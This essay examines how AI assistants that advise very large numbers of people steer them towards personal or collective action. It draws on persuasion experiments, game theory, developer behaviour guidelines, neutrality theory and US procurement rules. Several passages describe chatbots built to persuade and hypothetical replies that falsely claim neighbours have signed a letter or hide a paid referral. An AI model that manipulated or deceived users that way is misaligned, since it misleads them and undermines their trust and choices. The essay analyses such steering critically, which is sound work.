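An audit would show what assistants say, but not whether their answers steer anyone. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment so far, in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*. Their 1,201 American participants all scored as "Alarmed" about climate change on a short survey. One group discussed climate actions with a version of GPT-4.1 that had information on the effects of different actions and on each person's home, car and beliefs. A second group talked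 to the ordinary model, a third searched the web without AI summaries, and a fourth went straight to the final questions.

All participants ranked 14 personal actions by the emissions they save and said how likely they were to take them. They also rated how willing they were to take three collective actions: contacting elected officials, donating money and volunteering time.

| Group | Average error in ranking (places) | Intention to take high-impact personal actions (1 to 5) | Intention to act collectively (1 to 5) | Support for climate policies (0 to 100) |
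|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised climate chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 | 3.94 | 84.6 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 | 3.90 | 85.6 |
| Neither | 4.26 | 3.40 | 4.04 | 85.3 |

The personalised chatbot raised intentions to take high-impact personal actions by 0.20 points compared with web search. The average person who used it had stronger intentions than about 59 percent of those who searched the web. Its lead over doing nothing was slightly smaller and just missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. Its lead over the ordinary chatbot could easily have been chance, so the study doesn't show that the special instructions affected intentions.

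People who used the personalised chatbot also ranked the actions a little more accurately than people who did nothing, but this didn't explain their stronger intentions. The chatbot might have worked by picking out actions each person could take, or just by being encouraging.

The personalised chatbot made no detectable difference to collective action, with averages of 4.06 and 4.04. This is somewhat reassuring about crowding out, but the experiment could not rule out a small drop. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.17. That range includes the drop Goldwert and colleagues found after people saw rankings of personal actions, which would be about 0.05 to 0.07 points on this scale.

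Compared with no intervention, willingness to act collectively was 0.14 points lower after a web search and 0.10 points lower after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Remshard and colleagues did not test these gaps, because they compared each group only with the personalised chatbot group. Either gap could be due to chance, but both are in the direction we would expect from crowding out, and the ordinary chatbot most resembles what people use.

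Several features of the study would hide an effect on collective action. Participants were already alarmed and averaged 4 out of 5, so their scores had little room to rise. Before the experiment began, everyone also rated the claim that the fossil fuel industry stresses individual action to shift blame from itself, which may have led every group to think about systemic causes. The conversations were also about personal measures from the start, with example questions asking which actions would best cut "my carbon emissions" or whether a year of vegetarianism beats skipping a transatlantic flight.

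The experiment tested whether a conversation about personal action spills over to collective action, but not what happens when a chatbot recommends collective action. A chatbot given a list of local campaigns and told to suggest one that fits the user's free evenings might raise collective intentions, as the personalised version raised personal ones.

### Persuasion, intended and unintended

Not every chatbot changes people's plans. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to persuade Americans to use less single-use plastic and care more about the climate. Some people read a fixed statement, while others had a five-round chat, which drew on personal details in only some cases. The responses of the 1,129 people analysed barely changed. Remshard and colleagues, who designed their own chatbot with this study in mind, noted that the personalised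 chat had lowered people's environmental intentions compared with the fixed statement.

Doudkin and colleagues also ran the experiment with AI models playing participants. After the chat without personal details, support for climate policies rose by between 1 and 3 points out of 100 among real people, about 5 points among simulated copies of those people, and 10 among invented people. Studies that use an AI model to play the user are therefore likely to exaggerate how much an assistant's answers affect real users. The paper's estimate that chatting raised belief in climate change by about 3 points has the same problem, because roughly two-thirds of the participants behind it were simulated.

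Changes in opinion also tend to fade. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* reports that in Australian research, ChatGPT's effects on climate sceptics were small, inconsistent and tended to shrink over time. Remshard and colleagues report that the effect was gone after two weeks, while about 36 percent of the effect in a separate study of sceptics remained after a month.

Chatbots have done better at political persuasion. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the person had much less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to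 make their claims less accurate.

A second team, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025, tested chatbots on voters before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters around 10 points.

These experiments show that a short conversation can change political views, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence about ordinary advice, because the researchers had instructed the chatbots to persuade. An ordinary assistant might list ways to find a cheaper flat and leave out tenants' associations, without arguing against them. That omission may have less effect than an argument, or it may have more, since the user has nothing to disagree with.

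A 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues is closer to this quiet steering. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. As they typed, some were shown suggested words from an AI model that favoured one side, without any stated argument for it. Their writing shifted towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

A direct test would recruit tenants who had just received a rent increase and randomly assign each one an assistant that suggested only personal steps, an assistant that also suggested a collective step, or no assistant. Two weeks later, the researchers would ask what rent they were paying and whether they had spoken to a neighbour about it. If 10 percent of tenants would normally speak to a neighbour and the collective suggestion raised this to 15 percent, the study would need about 700 tenants in each group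 to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more per group than Remshard and colleagues had, but far fewer than the political studies recruited.

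## Loyalty to one user and advice given to millions

A housing adviser who sees one tenant from a building of twelve households can treat the other households' decisions as given, but an assistant that all twelve consult can't, because its advice partly determines those decisions. People generally want an adviser to be on their side, but an adviser that considers each person's interests separately can leave all of them worse off.

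Suppose all four players in the public goods game ask the same assistant how much to put in the pot.

1. A loyal assistant gives each user the advice that best serves that user's own interest.
2. Whatever the others do, each player earns more by keeping the money.
3. A loyal assistant therefore tells all four to keep it, and they end with 10 each.
4. An assistant that served everyone would tell all four to contribute, and they would end with 16 each.
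5. So all four would be better off with an assistant that was not loyal to them individually.

Derek Parfit described this kind of failure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if its aims are achieved less well when everyone successfully follows it than when no one does. In one of his examples, parents each do what is best for their own children, but all the children would do better if every parent considered everyone's children. Loyal assistants are in the same position. The problem can arise without anyone being selfish when each adviser looks after a different person.

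The conclusion compares two policies for the whole group, so it doesn't show that any one player got bad advice. A player who contributes along with everyone else ends with 16, but could have had 22 by holding back while the others contributed. That player could fairly complain that the assistant didn't give the most profitable advice.

The fourth step also assumes that everybody uses the assistant and follows its advice. If only $k$ of the four players contribute everything, each contributor ends with $4k$. Two followers would end with 8 each, less than the 10 they would have had if nobody contributed, while the other two players would end with 18 each. Three followers would end with 12 each. With a multiplier of 1.6, followers gain only if they make up more than 1/1.6 of the group, or 62.5 percent. If a quarter of the players used the assistant and it told them all to contribute, its users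 would end up poorer and everybody else richer.

### What users want from an adviser

The first two steps treat a user's interest as the money they take home. Many users also care about what happens to other people. Since each unit contributed costs the giver 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, a player who values a unit that goes to someone else more than half as much as a unit of their own would want to contribute. A loyal assistant should tell that player to contribute, even if nobody else does. Someone who asks "What can I do about climate change?" has already shown some concern for others, so an assistant that considered only the user's own comfort would misread the request.

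In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposed assistants that try to emulate their user's values and preferences, to amplify the user rather than replace them. This is a strong form of loyalty, but the assistant would be as generous or as selfish as its user, so the proposal avoids the bad result only to the extent that users already care about one another.

Even a completely selfish player can have a reason to want a collective remedy. If the group could vote to fine players who hold back, a loyal assistant could recommend voting for the fine solely because it would make the user 6 units richer. Without such a rule, the assistant couldn't recommend that a selfish user contribute. Loyalty therefore conflicts much more with unrewarded sacrifice than with collective remedies, although campaigning for a rule can itself be an unrewarded sacrifice.

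Users may also want to know what serves them and what serves the group. An assistant could tell each player, "You'll earn the most by keeping your money, whatever the others do, but if all four of you contribute, you'll each end up with more than if nobody does." This is honest and leaves the decision to the player. It probably wouldn't get four selfish players to contribute, but it would show them why they might want an agreement.

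An assistant that secretly served everyone might tell a tenant that joining a rent campaign was in the tenant's interest when the risk of losing the lease made that untrue. A tenant who found this out would have good reason to doubt the assistant's other advice, including true statements about tenants' rights. The discovery would also affect far more people than exposing a dishonest human adviser would, because other users would know that the same model was advising them. An assistant can have limits on its loyalty without deceiving anyone if users know about the limits in advance, just as clients don't feel betrayed when their lawyer refuses to lie to a judge.

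### When a shared recommendation is enough

In some games, everybody can safely follow the same advice. The economist Robert Aumann gave a general account of such advice in 1974. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a device recommends an action to each player, and no player can expect to gain by disobeying as long as the others obey. A traffic light, the usual example, signals one driver to stop and another to go. Neither wants to disobey, because the alternative is a crash or a pointless wait.

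An assistant that advises the whole group could work the same way. The table compares the public goods game with Gross and De Dreu's game in which going alone costs 60 points, assuming everyone else follows the assistant's recommendation.

| Game and recommendation | Player follows it | Player's best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contribute everything | 16 | 22, by keeping everything |
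| Public goods: keep everything | 10 | Less than 10, by contributing |
| Individual cost of 60: pay 40 into the shared pool | 60 | 40, by going alone |
| Individual cost of 60: go alone | 40 | 0, by relying on the shared pool |

In the public goods game, selfish players will reject a recommendation to contribute even if they know that everyone else has received and accepted it, so keeping everything is the only correlated equilibrium. But when going alone costs 60, a recommendation to pay a fair share is safe for a player who expects the others to follow it. An assistant that serves each user and an assistant that serves everyone would then give the same advice, if they expect enough people to follow it.

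Advice to go alone is also self-fulfilling. If an assistant tells all four players to protect themselves, each is right to do so, and they keep 160 points between them instead of 240. No single player could tell from the outcome that the advice was poor, because anyone who relied on the shared pool would have lost everything.

Giving everyone the same recommendation picks one of the stable outcomes that the players might have reached on their own. Correlated equilibrium adds more when people need different instructions. Suppose one of four households has to visit the landlord about a broken boiler. A visit is worth $100 to each household and costs the visitor $40 in time and worry. If an assistant picks one household at random and tells the rest to stay at home, nobody gains by disobeying, and the average household gains $90. If the four decide separately and each goes with the same probability,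 in equilibrium there is about a 29 percent chance that nobody goes, and the average gain falls to $60. But the assistant would have to know that four separate conversations were about the same building and use one household's conversation to advise another, which many users would object to.

Real problems often mix the two kinds of game. If a landlord will negotiate once eight of twelve households sign a letter, a household that expects exactly seven others to sign does best by signing too, but one that expects nine others can leave it to them. Staying late at an office may be mostly a coordination problem, since a manager can't easily punish twenty people for leaving at six. Cutting emissions remains a free rider problem however many people get the same advice, although shared advice might help neighbours agree on something smaller, such as a joint order for solar panels.

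### What the players have to know

A shared recommendation helps only if people know that others have received it and expect enough of them to act on it. When going alone costs 60, paying a fair share is worthwhile if the chance that the other three will all pay is above 2/3. If each of them independently gets and follows the advice with probability $r$, and otherwise goes alone, then $r^3$ must be above 2/3, so $r$ must be above 87 percent. If 90 percent of people use the assistant and 90 percent of those follow it, $r$ is 81 percent and all three will pay only about 53 percent of the time. Users whose assistant told them to rely on the group would then do worse on average than if they went alone.

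The tenants' letter has more room for refusals because it needs only eight of the twelve households to sign. If the user signs and each of the other eleven households has a 50 percent chance of signing, the letter succeeds about 27 percent of the time. If a shared adviser raised each household's chance to 70 percent, the letter would succeed about 79 percent of the time. A fairly modest influence on each household can therefore greatly change the group's chance of success.

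Private chats are poorly suited to creating this kind of confidence. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and widely watched advertisements help people coordinate because everyone who sees them knows that others are seeing them too. A tenant who asks an assistant for advice sees only their own reply and can't tell whether a neighbour got the same one. The neighbour may use a different assistant, or may have worded the question differently and received advice about budgeting.

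The assistant shouldn't fill this gap by claiming that the neighbours have agreed to sign. The claim might come true if all twelve households believed it, but the assistant has no evidence for it when it speaks to the first. It would do better to suggest one message to all twelve households, with replies that everyone can see. The households can then check for themselves who has agreed, even if they use different assistants or none.

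### An answer that works as a policy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of its public document on how its models should behave, referred to systems that interact with "hundreds of millions of users". In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If one in 10,000 of them asked about a rent increase in a given week, 120,000 people would get an answer. If a sentence about neighbours in that answer led 2% of them to knock on a door, it would produce 2,400 conversations a week.

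These proportions are invented, but they show why a developer has to think about answers differently than a friend does. A friend advises one person whose circumstances they know, while a developer's choice of training and instructions affects the reply to everyone who sends a similar message, much as a rule does.

Personal advice can also fail when too many people get it. If one tenant asks where to find a cheaper flat, naming a cheap district is useful. If 500 tenants get the same tip and the district has 50 vacant flats, at least 450 can't use it, and landlords there may raise the rent. An assistant that judged each reply separately could rate them all as helpful and still be wrong about their combined effect.

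An assistant that thinks about its answer as a policy can still respond to details of the user's situation, such as a notice period, a disability or the user's statement that the neighbours have already refused. The policy is a rule for responding to such details. It should be possible to defend that rule to everyone who would get advice based on it, including the tenant for whom organising is too risky.

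### Mass influence and mass inaction

An assistant that urged over a billion people towards particular campaigns would have a kind of political influence that no union or party has. Experiments in which chatbots moved voters' opinions by several points suggest that this influence needn't be trivial, at least for a while. The assistant might also give the same bad advice in every similar workplace until its developer noticed, whereas a thousand union representatives who misjudge the risk of retaliation will misjudge it in different ways, and some will warn the others.

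The opposite worry is that assistants will encourage everyone to act alone. If an assistant answers every rent question with ways to economise or move, each tenant may conclude that nobody nearby is willing to act. The assistant might also reduce contact between neighbours without advising against it. A tenant who once would have knocked next door to ask whether a 15 percent increase was legal can now ask the assistant instead, and neither household learns that the other got the same letter. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it would occur even if the assistant's answers were accurate.

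Both worries arise because one model answers many people, so defaulting to personal advice is no safer just because it looks less political. But the two kinds of influence need different corrections. Recommending that users join a named campaign pushes everyone towards a goal the developer has picked. If the assistant instead suggests asking whether the neighbours got the same letter, each building decides what to do, and some will do nothing. This suggestion reduces the risk of mass inaction while giving the developer much less control over the result.

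This caution has a drawback, because a shared recommendation makes cooperation safe partly by being definite. People told "you could ask the neighbours" have less reason to expect others to act than people told "sign the letter". Neighbours in one building can make up for this by agreeing on a definite plan themselves, but people in a national campaign can't, so an assistant would have to do more of the coordinating. The worry about mass influence is most serious in that case.

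### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended the values as a framework for handling tensions between immediate instructions and long-term goals, and between individual interests and those of society as a whole. The second tension is the conflict in the loyalty argument.

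OpenAI does not want its models to resolve the first tension by pursuing the general good on their own initiative. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the reorganisation, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, while its models should follow instructions within set limits. OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." This is a good objection to an assistant that overrides its users, but a weaker objection to one that mentions a collective option, because the company has to choose what its models mention in any case.

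In the October version, OpenAI also warns that a model weakens people's agency when it replaces their decisions with its own guesses about their true wishes or its own view of where society should go (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may still point out relevant information and overlooked consequences and help the user reflect. Under these rules, GPT could tell a player in the public goods game what everyone would earn by contributing, but it should not assume that a player who asked how to earn the most secretly wanted to be generous.

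In January 2026, Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. Anthropic wants Claude to help people on their own terms and respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. Claude should take special responsibility for not causing harm to others, but the constitution places many limits on intervening unasked to prevent harms that Claude did not cause. It also treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation, which would apply to an assistant that secretly steered its user for everyone's benefit.

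The constitution recognises the problem of scale more directly. It notes that copies of the same model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. It also recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall, which is very close to treating an answer as a policy. But the best response overall can still be one that serves each sender separately, so the exercise doesn't by itself require Claude to count the effects senders have on one another.

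The two companies' defaults on political topics are similar. GPT should approach questions objectively but can take a particular perspective if a user or developer explicitly asks for one. It should not infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that suggested policy campaigns to a charity worker and efficient light bulbs to a CFO only because it had guessed their politics would go against this default. Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions, though it should state clear evidence plainly.

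OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced a version with a rule against the assistant steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by omitting certain viewpoints. Giving the tenant six tips on moving and one vague line about neighbours seems to fit that description, but the imbalance may come from patterns in the training text, and the rule doesn't clearly cover steering that nobody intended.

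### The three requests under these rules

For the climate question, both documents support the assistant giving accurate information about household measures and allow it to mention voting or joining a campaign. OpenAI's human agency principle calls for strengthening people's ability to understand their situation, make decisions and act. An answer limited to shopping would do this less well. A carbon tax is contested, so the assistant should explain it without campaigning for it. Neither company seems to have published guidance on how much of the answer to devote to each kind of action.

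The request "Help me cope" is harder. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the October rules, GPT must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, so three paragraphs on understaffing would be a poor reply to the exhausted nurse. GPT could probably ask in one sentence whether her colleagues have the same problem, since that offers information she may have overlooked. GPT should also encourage users' connections with other people where this fits their goals. OpenAI wrote that guidance mainly to keep GPT from becoming a substitute for human relationships, so reading it as advice to join a union would stretch its meaning.

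Other people's interests are clearest in the rent message. OpenAI's value of care extends to people affected by the work, including the landlord. GPT should still help a tenant bargain, because every successful rent negotiation costs the landlord money and refusing on those grounds would rule them all out. Care for others matters more when an assistant can act for the user. Side effects that would harm other people beyond accepted social norms, or put a large unexpected burden on the user, require explicit and specific permission. An agent with access to the tenant's email therefore shouldn't respond to "sort out this rent increase" by writing to eleven neighbours, since a complaint that reached the landlord could put the tenant's lease at risk.

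Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach the model much about difficult cases. The three requests are difficult cases because several of the values apply and none is decisive. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so we can't tell from the rules what users will get.

The assistant may owe something to parties other than the user. A hospital could offer its nurses a wellbeing app built on one of these models and instruct it to discuss only sleep and relaxation. OpenAI gives developers' instructions priority over users', within its own limits, and Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude discusses. Anthropic does not let businesses turn Claude against the people using it, and Claude should at least tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. A nurse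 who asked the hospital's app about staffing would then learn that she needed to ask someone else, but the app might never raise the subject if she didn't.

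## Whether any default can be neutral

A developer worried about influencing so many people might look for a default that favours nobody. There may be no such default, for this reason:

1. Every answer includes some options, leaves out others, and puts the ones it includes in some order.
2. The choice of options and their order affect what users do.
3. So every answer steers.

The first step is hard to deny. No reply can list everything a tenant might do about a rent increase, and even a refusal to advise leaves the tenant with whatever ideas they already had. Good evidence supports the second step as a generalisation. Sunstein (2016) pointed out in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that viewers choose television stations numbered 2 or 3 more readily than those numbered 150 or 200, although changing channels takes almost no effort. In a 2013 study of local elections in California,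 Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant found that candidates listed first won four to five percentage points more often than they would have without order effects.

But not every answer changes what its reader does. Someone who has already decided to move out will probably ignore a line about the neighbours wherever it appears. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that any default probably steers some of the people who get it.

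Some American states rotate the order of names on ballots between districts so that no candidate is listed first everywhere. An assistant could similarly vary the order of its suggestions. That would roughly cancel order effects across users, but it wouldn't help the developer decide which suggestions to include.

### The cafeteria manager

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used a similar argument to defend nudges. In their example, Carolyn runs school cafeterias and knows that students tend to take the food they notice first. She has to put the food somewhere, so she might as well arrange it to make the students better off.

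In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) argued that any cafeteria layout will influence students, but Carolyn doesn't have to try to improve their diets. She could arrange the food at random or to maximise profits. Critics such as Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that influence is unavoidable, but see a moral difference between a layout designed to affect choices and one that wasn't, because only a designed layout puts students' choices under another person's control. On this view, a developer that had never thought about how often its assistant mentions collective action would be less open to complaint than one that had adjusted the frequency.

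Ivanković and Moles argued that this difference becomes insignificant when the person in charge can reliably predict the effects of every available layout, including the existing one. They contrasted Carolyn with Naïve Bill, who has studied the subject for a week and can predict the effects of only one layout. A customer can fairly object if Bill tries that layout, because he could have left the food alone. Carolyn will knowingly produce some pattern of choices whatever she does, so customers can object only to which pattern she picks.

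Developers currently resemble Bill more than Carolyn, since nobody seems to have tested how tenants respond to a line about neighbours. A developer that ran this test would become responsible for the predictable effects of including the line or leaving it out. This gives companies an incentive not to run it, though a company with hundreds of millions of users would have a poor excuse for not doing so.

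Another critic, Gregory Mitchell, objected that people can overcome such influences, for example by giving reasons for their choices. Ivanković and Moles replied that attention is limited. A student may heed the cafeteria's warning posters for a few days and then become preoccupied with exams. An assistant that asked users to reflect on every suggestion would probably have the same problem.

### Honest and dishonest influence

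Suppose one reply falsely tells the tenant that most of the neighbours have already signed a letter. A second recommends moving because a lettings website pays the assistant's developer for referrals, but doesn't mention the payment. A third says, "You could also ask whether your neighbours got the same letter." All three may steer the tenant, but only the third is accurate and has no hidden purpose. Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse the first two replies, because the developer could easily have avoided the lie and the secret payment.

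Influence is also less troubling when people can easily refuse it. Sunstein described a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans about eight nudges, most of which had majority support in both countries. But fewer than half of the Americans accepted a rule that would add a climate fee to plane tickets unless the passenger opted out. Sunstein thought many people object to having their inertia used against them when a choice is expensive or morally sensitive. A suggestion in a chat is easier to refuse than such a fee, because the user can refuse it by doing nothing. An omission by the assistant is harder to resist, since a tenant who has never heard of tenants' associations won't think to ask about them.

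Disclosing a default makes an assistant more honest, but it doesn't remove the default's influence. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) cited evidence that biased models can affect people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. So an assistant that told users it focused on individual action might steer them just as much as one that didn't.

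### Aim, effect and coverage

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim, which means not trying to favour one side, from neutrality of effect, which means not favouring one side in practice. He thought a state could be neutral in aim among its citizens' views of the good life, but that even a just constitution would unavoidably help some ways of life gain followers. The distinction also applies to a company that advises a billion people.

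Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect both have problems. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), gave the example of a state that establishes an official church because legislators think this will make the government more respected, without judging whether the religion is true. The policy is neutral in aim, yet it plainly favours one religion. Similarly, a company that removed every mention of campaigning from its assistant's answers just to avoid complaints would not be trying to promote personal action, but its assistant would promote it anyway. Neutrality of effect, by contrast, rules out almost everything, since even free speech makes unpopular ways of life harder to sustain.

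Patten proposed neutrality of treatment, which depends on the help each side gets rather than on the intention or the result. If a town lets any group book its field, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is balanced coverage, which means describing individual and collective action with similar care and practical detail.

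The three standards can disagree about the same answer to "What can I do about climate change?"

| Answer | Neutral in aim? | Neutral in effect? | Balanced coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household measures only, because the user wrote "I" | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Household measures and campaigning, in equal detail | Yes | Probably not, because campaigning takes more effort | Yes |
| Extra help with campaigning, to make up for the effort | No | Perhaps | No |

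Neutrality of effect also needs a baseline. Suppose that without an assistant, 100 of every 1,000 users would insulate their homes and 20 would join a campaign. After a balanced answer, 150 insulate and 30 join. The answer added 50 people who insulate and 10 who campaign, but it increased both groups by half. The effects are equal if we compare proportions but not if we compare numbers, and people could reasonably choose either. The result would also change if the baseline were what users do after a web search.

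Coverage is easier to check, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an option. Campaigns for a carbon tax, for nuclear power and against a local wind farm are all collective action. An answer that split its words evenly between personal action and the carbon tax campaign, and never mentioned the other two campaigns, would be balanced between personal and collective action but not between political positions. Balance also doesn't require an assistant to give a false claim about the climate the same treatment as a true one.

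Leaving the choice entirely to the user isn't obviously neutral either. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) responded to the worry that his kind of liberalism is "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism". Thomas Nagel had objected that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point favours people who mainly want to pursue their own path without interference. Similarly, someone who thinks tenants should make decisions about their building together may think an assistant has already taken a side if it asks each tenant for their private preference.

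Neutrality still has value despite these difficulties. Patten treated it as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, and he based it on fairness without claiming that fairness is itself neutral. Even Joseph Raz, a leading critic of neutrality, thought people could depart from it to different degrees. A developer can therefore reduce an obvious imbalance without first finding a perfectly neutral answer.

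### How left and right explain problems

In the United States, individual and systemic explanations of social problems have a political slant. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 48 percent of Republicans said that lack of effort was more often to blame for a person being poor, while 31 percent blamed circumstances beyond the person's control. Among Democrats, 18 percent blamed lack of effort and 69 percent blamed circumstances. Gallup found in 2024 that 90 percent of Democrats but 32 percent of Republicans thought the federal government should ensure that all Americans have health coverage. An assistant that always attributed poverty or illness to the system, or always to personal choices, would sound more like one party than the other.

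A systemic frame can also widen these differences. In a 2009 experiment by Sarah Gollust and colleagues, people read news articles that gave different explanations for type 2 diabetes. An article about social causes, such as neighbourhoods with little healthy food, increased the gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for preventive policies.

Evidence on climate suggests that people's acceptance of a problem depends partly on which systemic remedy is proposed. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) gave people a scientific statement about rising temperatures along with a possible remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market innovation. The remedy made no clear difference to Democrats' answers. But in another experiment, about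 violent break-ins, it was supporters of gun control who played down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. So people on both sides may play down a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy.

Personal measures can have political associations too. Dena Gromet and colleagues found in 2013 that more conservative Americans were less likely to buy an expensive energy-efficient light bulb when it carried a label about protecting the environment. An assistant that suggested only personal measures would therefore not entirely avoid politics.

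### Conservatives organise too

The surveys above measure beliefs about blame and government, so they don't show that conservatives dislike acting together. In a 2017 Pew survey, 21 percent of American gun owners said they had contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12 percent of non-owners. In *Firepower* (2021), the political scientist Matthew Lacombe traced much of the National Rifle Association's influence to its success in giving gun owners a shared identity and getting them to write to officials.

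Churches organise people for politics and for mutual aid. Members of Christian health care sharing ministries, for example, pay one another's medical bills. This collective response to a shared problem doesn't require a government programme, and it appeals to many people who would oppose one.

Neighbourhood associations are harder to place on the left or right. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns for *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), and found that only about 15 percent of comments on proposed housing supported it. Given the state, many of the objectors probably voted for Democrats, but they were organising to protect their neighbourhoods from change.

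Collective action is much less partisan than government regulation. Telling a user "ask whether your neighbours have the same problem" could lead to a tenants' union, a prayer group or a campaign against new flats, whereas recommending a rent cap favours one side of a political dispute.

An assistant that sends someone to a local group may influence their political opinions in ways they don't expect, even if it never expresses an opinion itself. Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists for *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008) and found that nearly half had not held firm anti-abortion views when they first became involved. Many went to a meeting because a friend asked them, and their beliefs developed afterwards.

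### Approximate neutrality and pluralism

Fisher and colleagues argued that complete political neutrality is impossible for AI. Their reasons included that moderate views are also political positions, that inaction favours the stronger side, and that neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance. The last reason is weaker than it seems, because it's possible to treat two sides alike from a motive that isn't neutral. As Patten noted, the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship.

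The paper's more useful contribution is a list of eight ways to get closer to neutrality:

- In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related facts without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias.
- Across all its answers, a model can treat everyone the same, reflect each user's own bias, or have its developer publish its general biases.
- Across the whole market, people can choose among models with different biases.

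These methods conflict. Treating everyone the same would give the CFO and the charity worker the same climate advice, while reflecting each user's bias would give them different advice, as some models already seem inclined to do. Publishing a model's biases respects users' choices, but few tenants will read about its political leanings before asking about their rent.

Fisher and colleagues also tested several models. GPT-4o presented multiple views on 99.3 percent of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 percent. On questions about universal human rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views 68.8 percent of the time, although the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate. The models are now old, and GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also did the labelling. The questions asked for opinions, so the results don't show which remedies a model would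 offer to someone asking for help.

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues defined three kinds of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

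Distributional pluralism suits a model that simulates a survey, but it works badly for advice. Suppose 30 percent of the public would advise a tenant to organise. If all twelve households in a building asked a distributional model, on average only three or four would hear about organising, even though the letter needs eight signatures. Each household's advice would depend on chance rather than on its situation.

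Overton pluralism fits the climate request better because a user can read about several kinds of action and choose. Researchers have made it easier to build. An earlier method combined a main model with several others representing different communities, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give several perspectives. But someone must still decide which answers are reasonable. A rent strike might be reasonable advice in a city that protects it but reckless in one that lets landlords evict strikers.

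### Rules for models the US government buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers language models that federal agencies buy, not the assistants people use at home, though developers may sell similar models to agencies and the public. The order requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools. To meet the neutrality requirement, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

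The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they must give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They can ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of answers to paired political prompts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

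Agencies have since applied the order in different ways. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, put a new contract clause into effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops an earlier draft's ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause is interim, and formal rulemaking will follow. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo dated October 20 restates the original principles, supplies contract language for enforcing them, and makes compliance mandatory.

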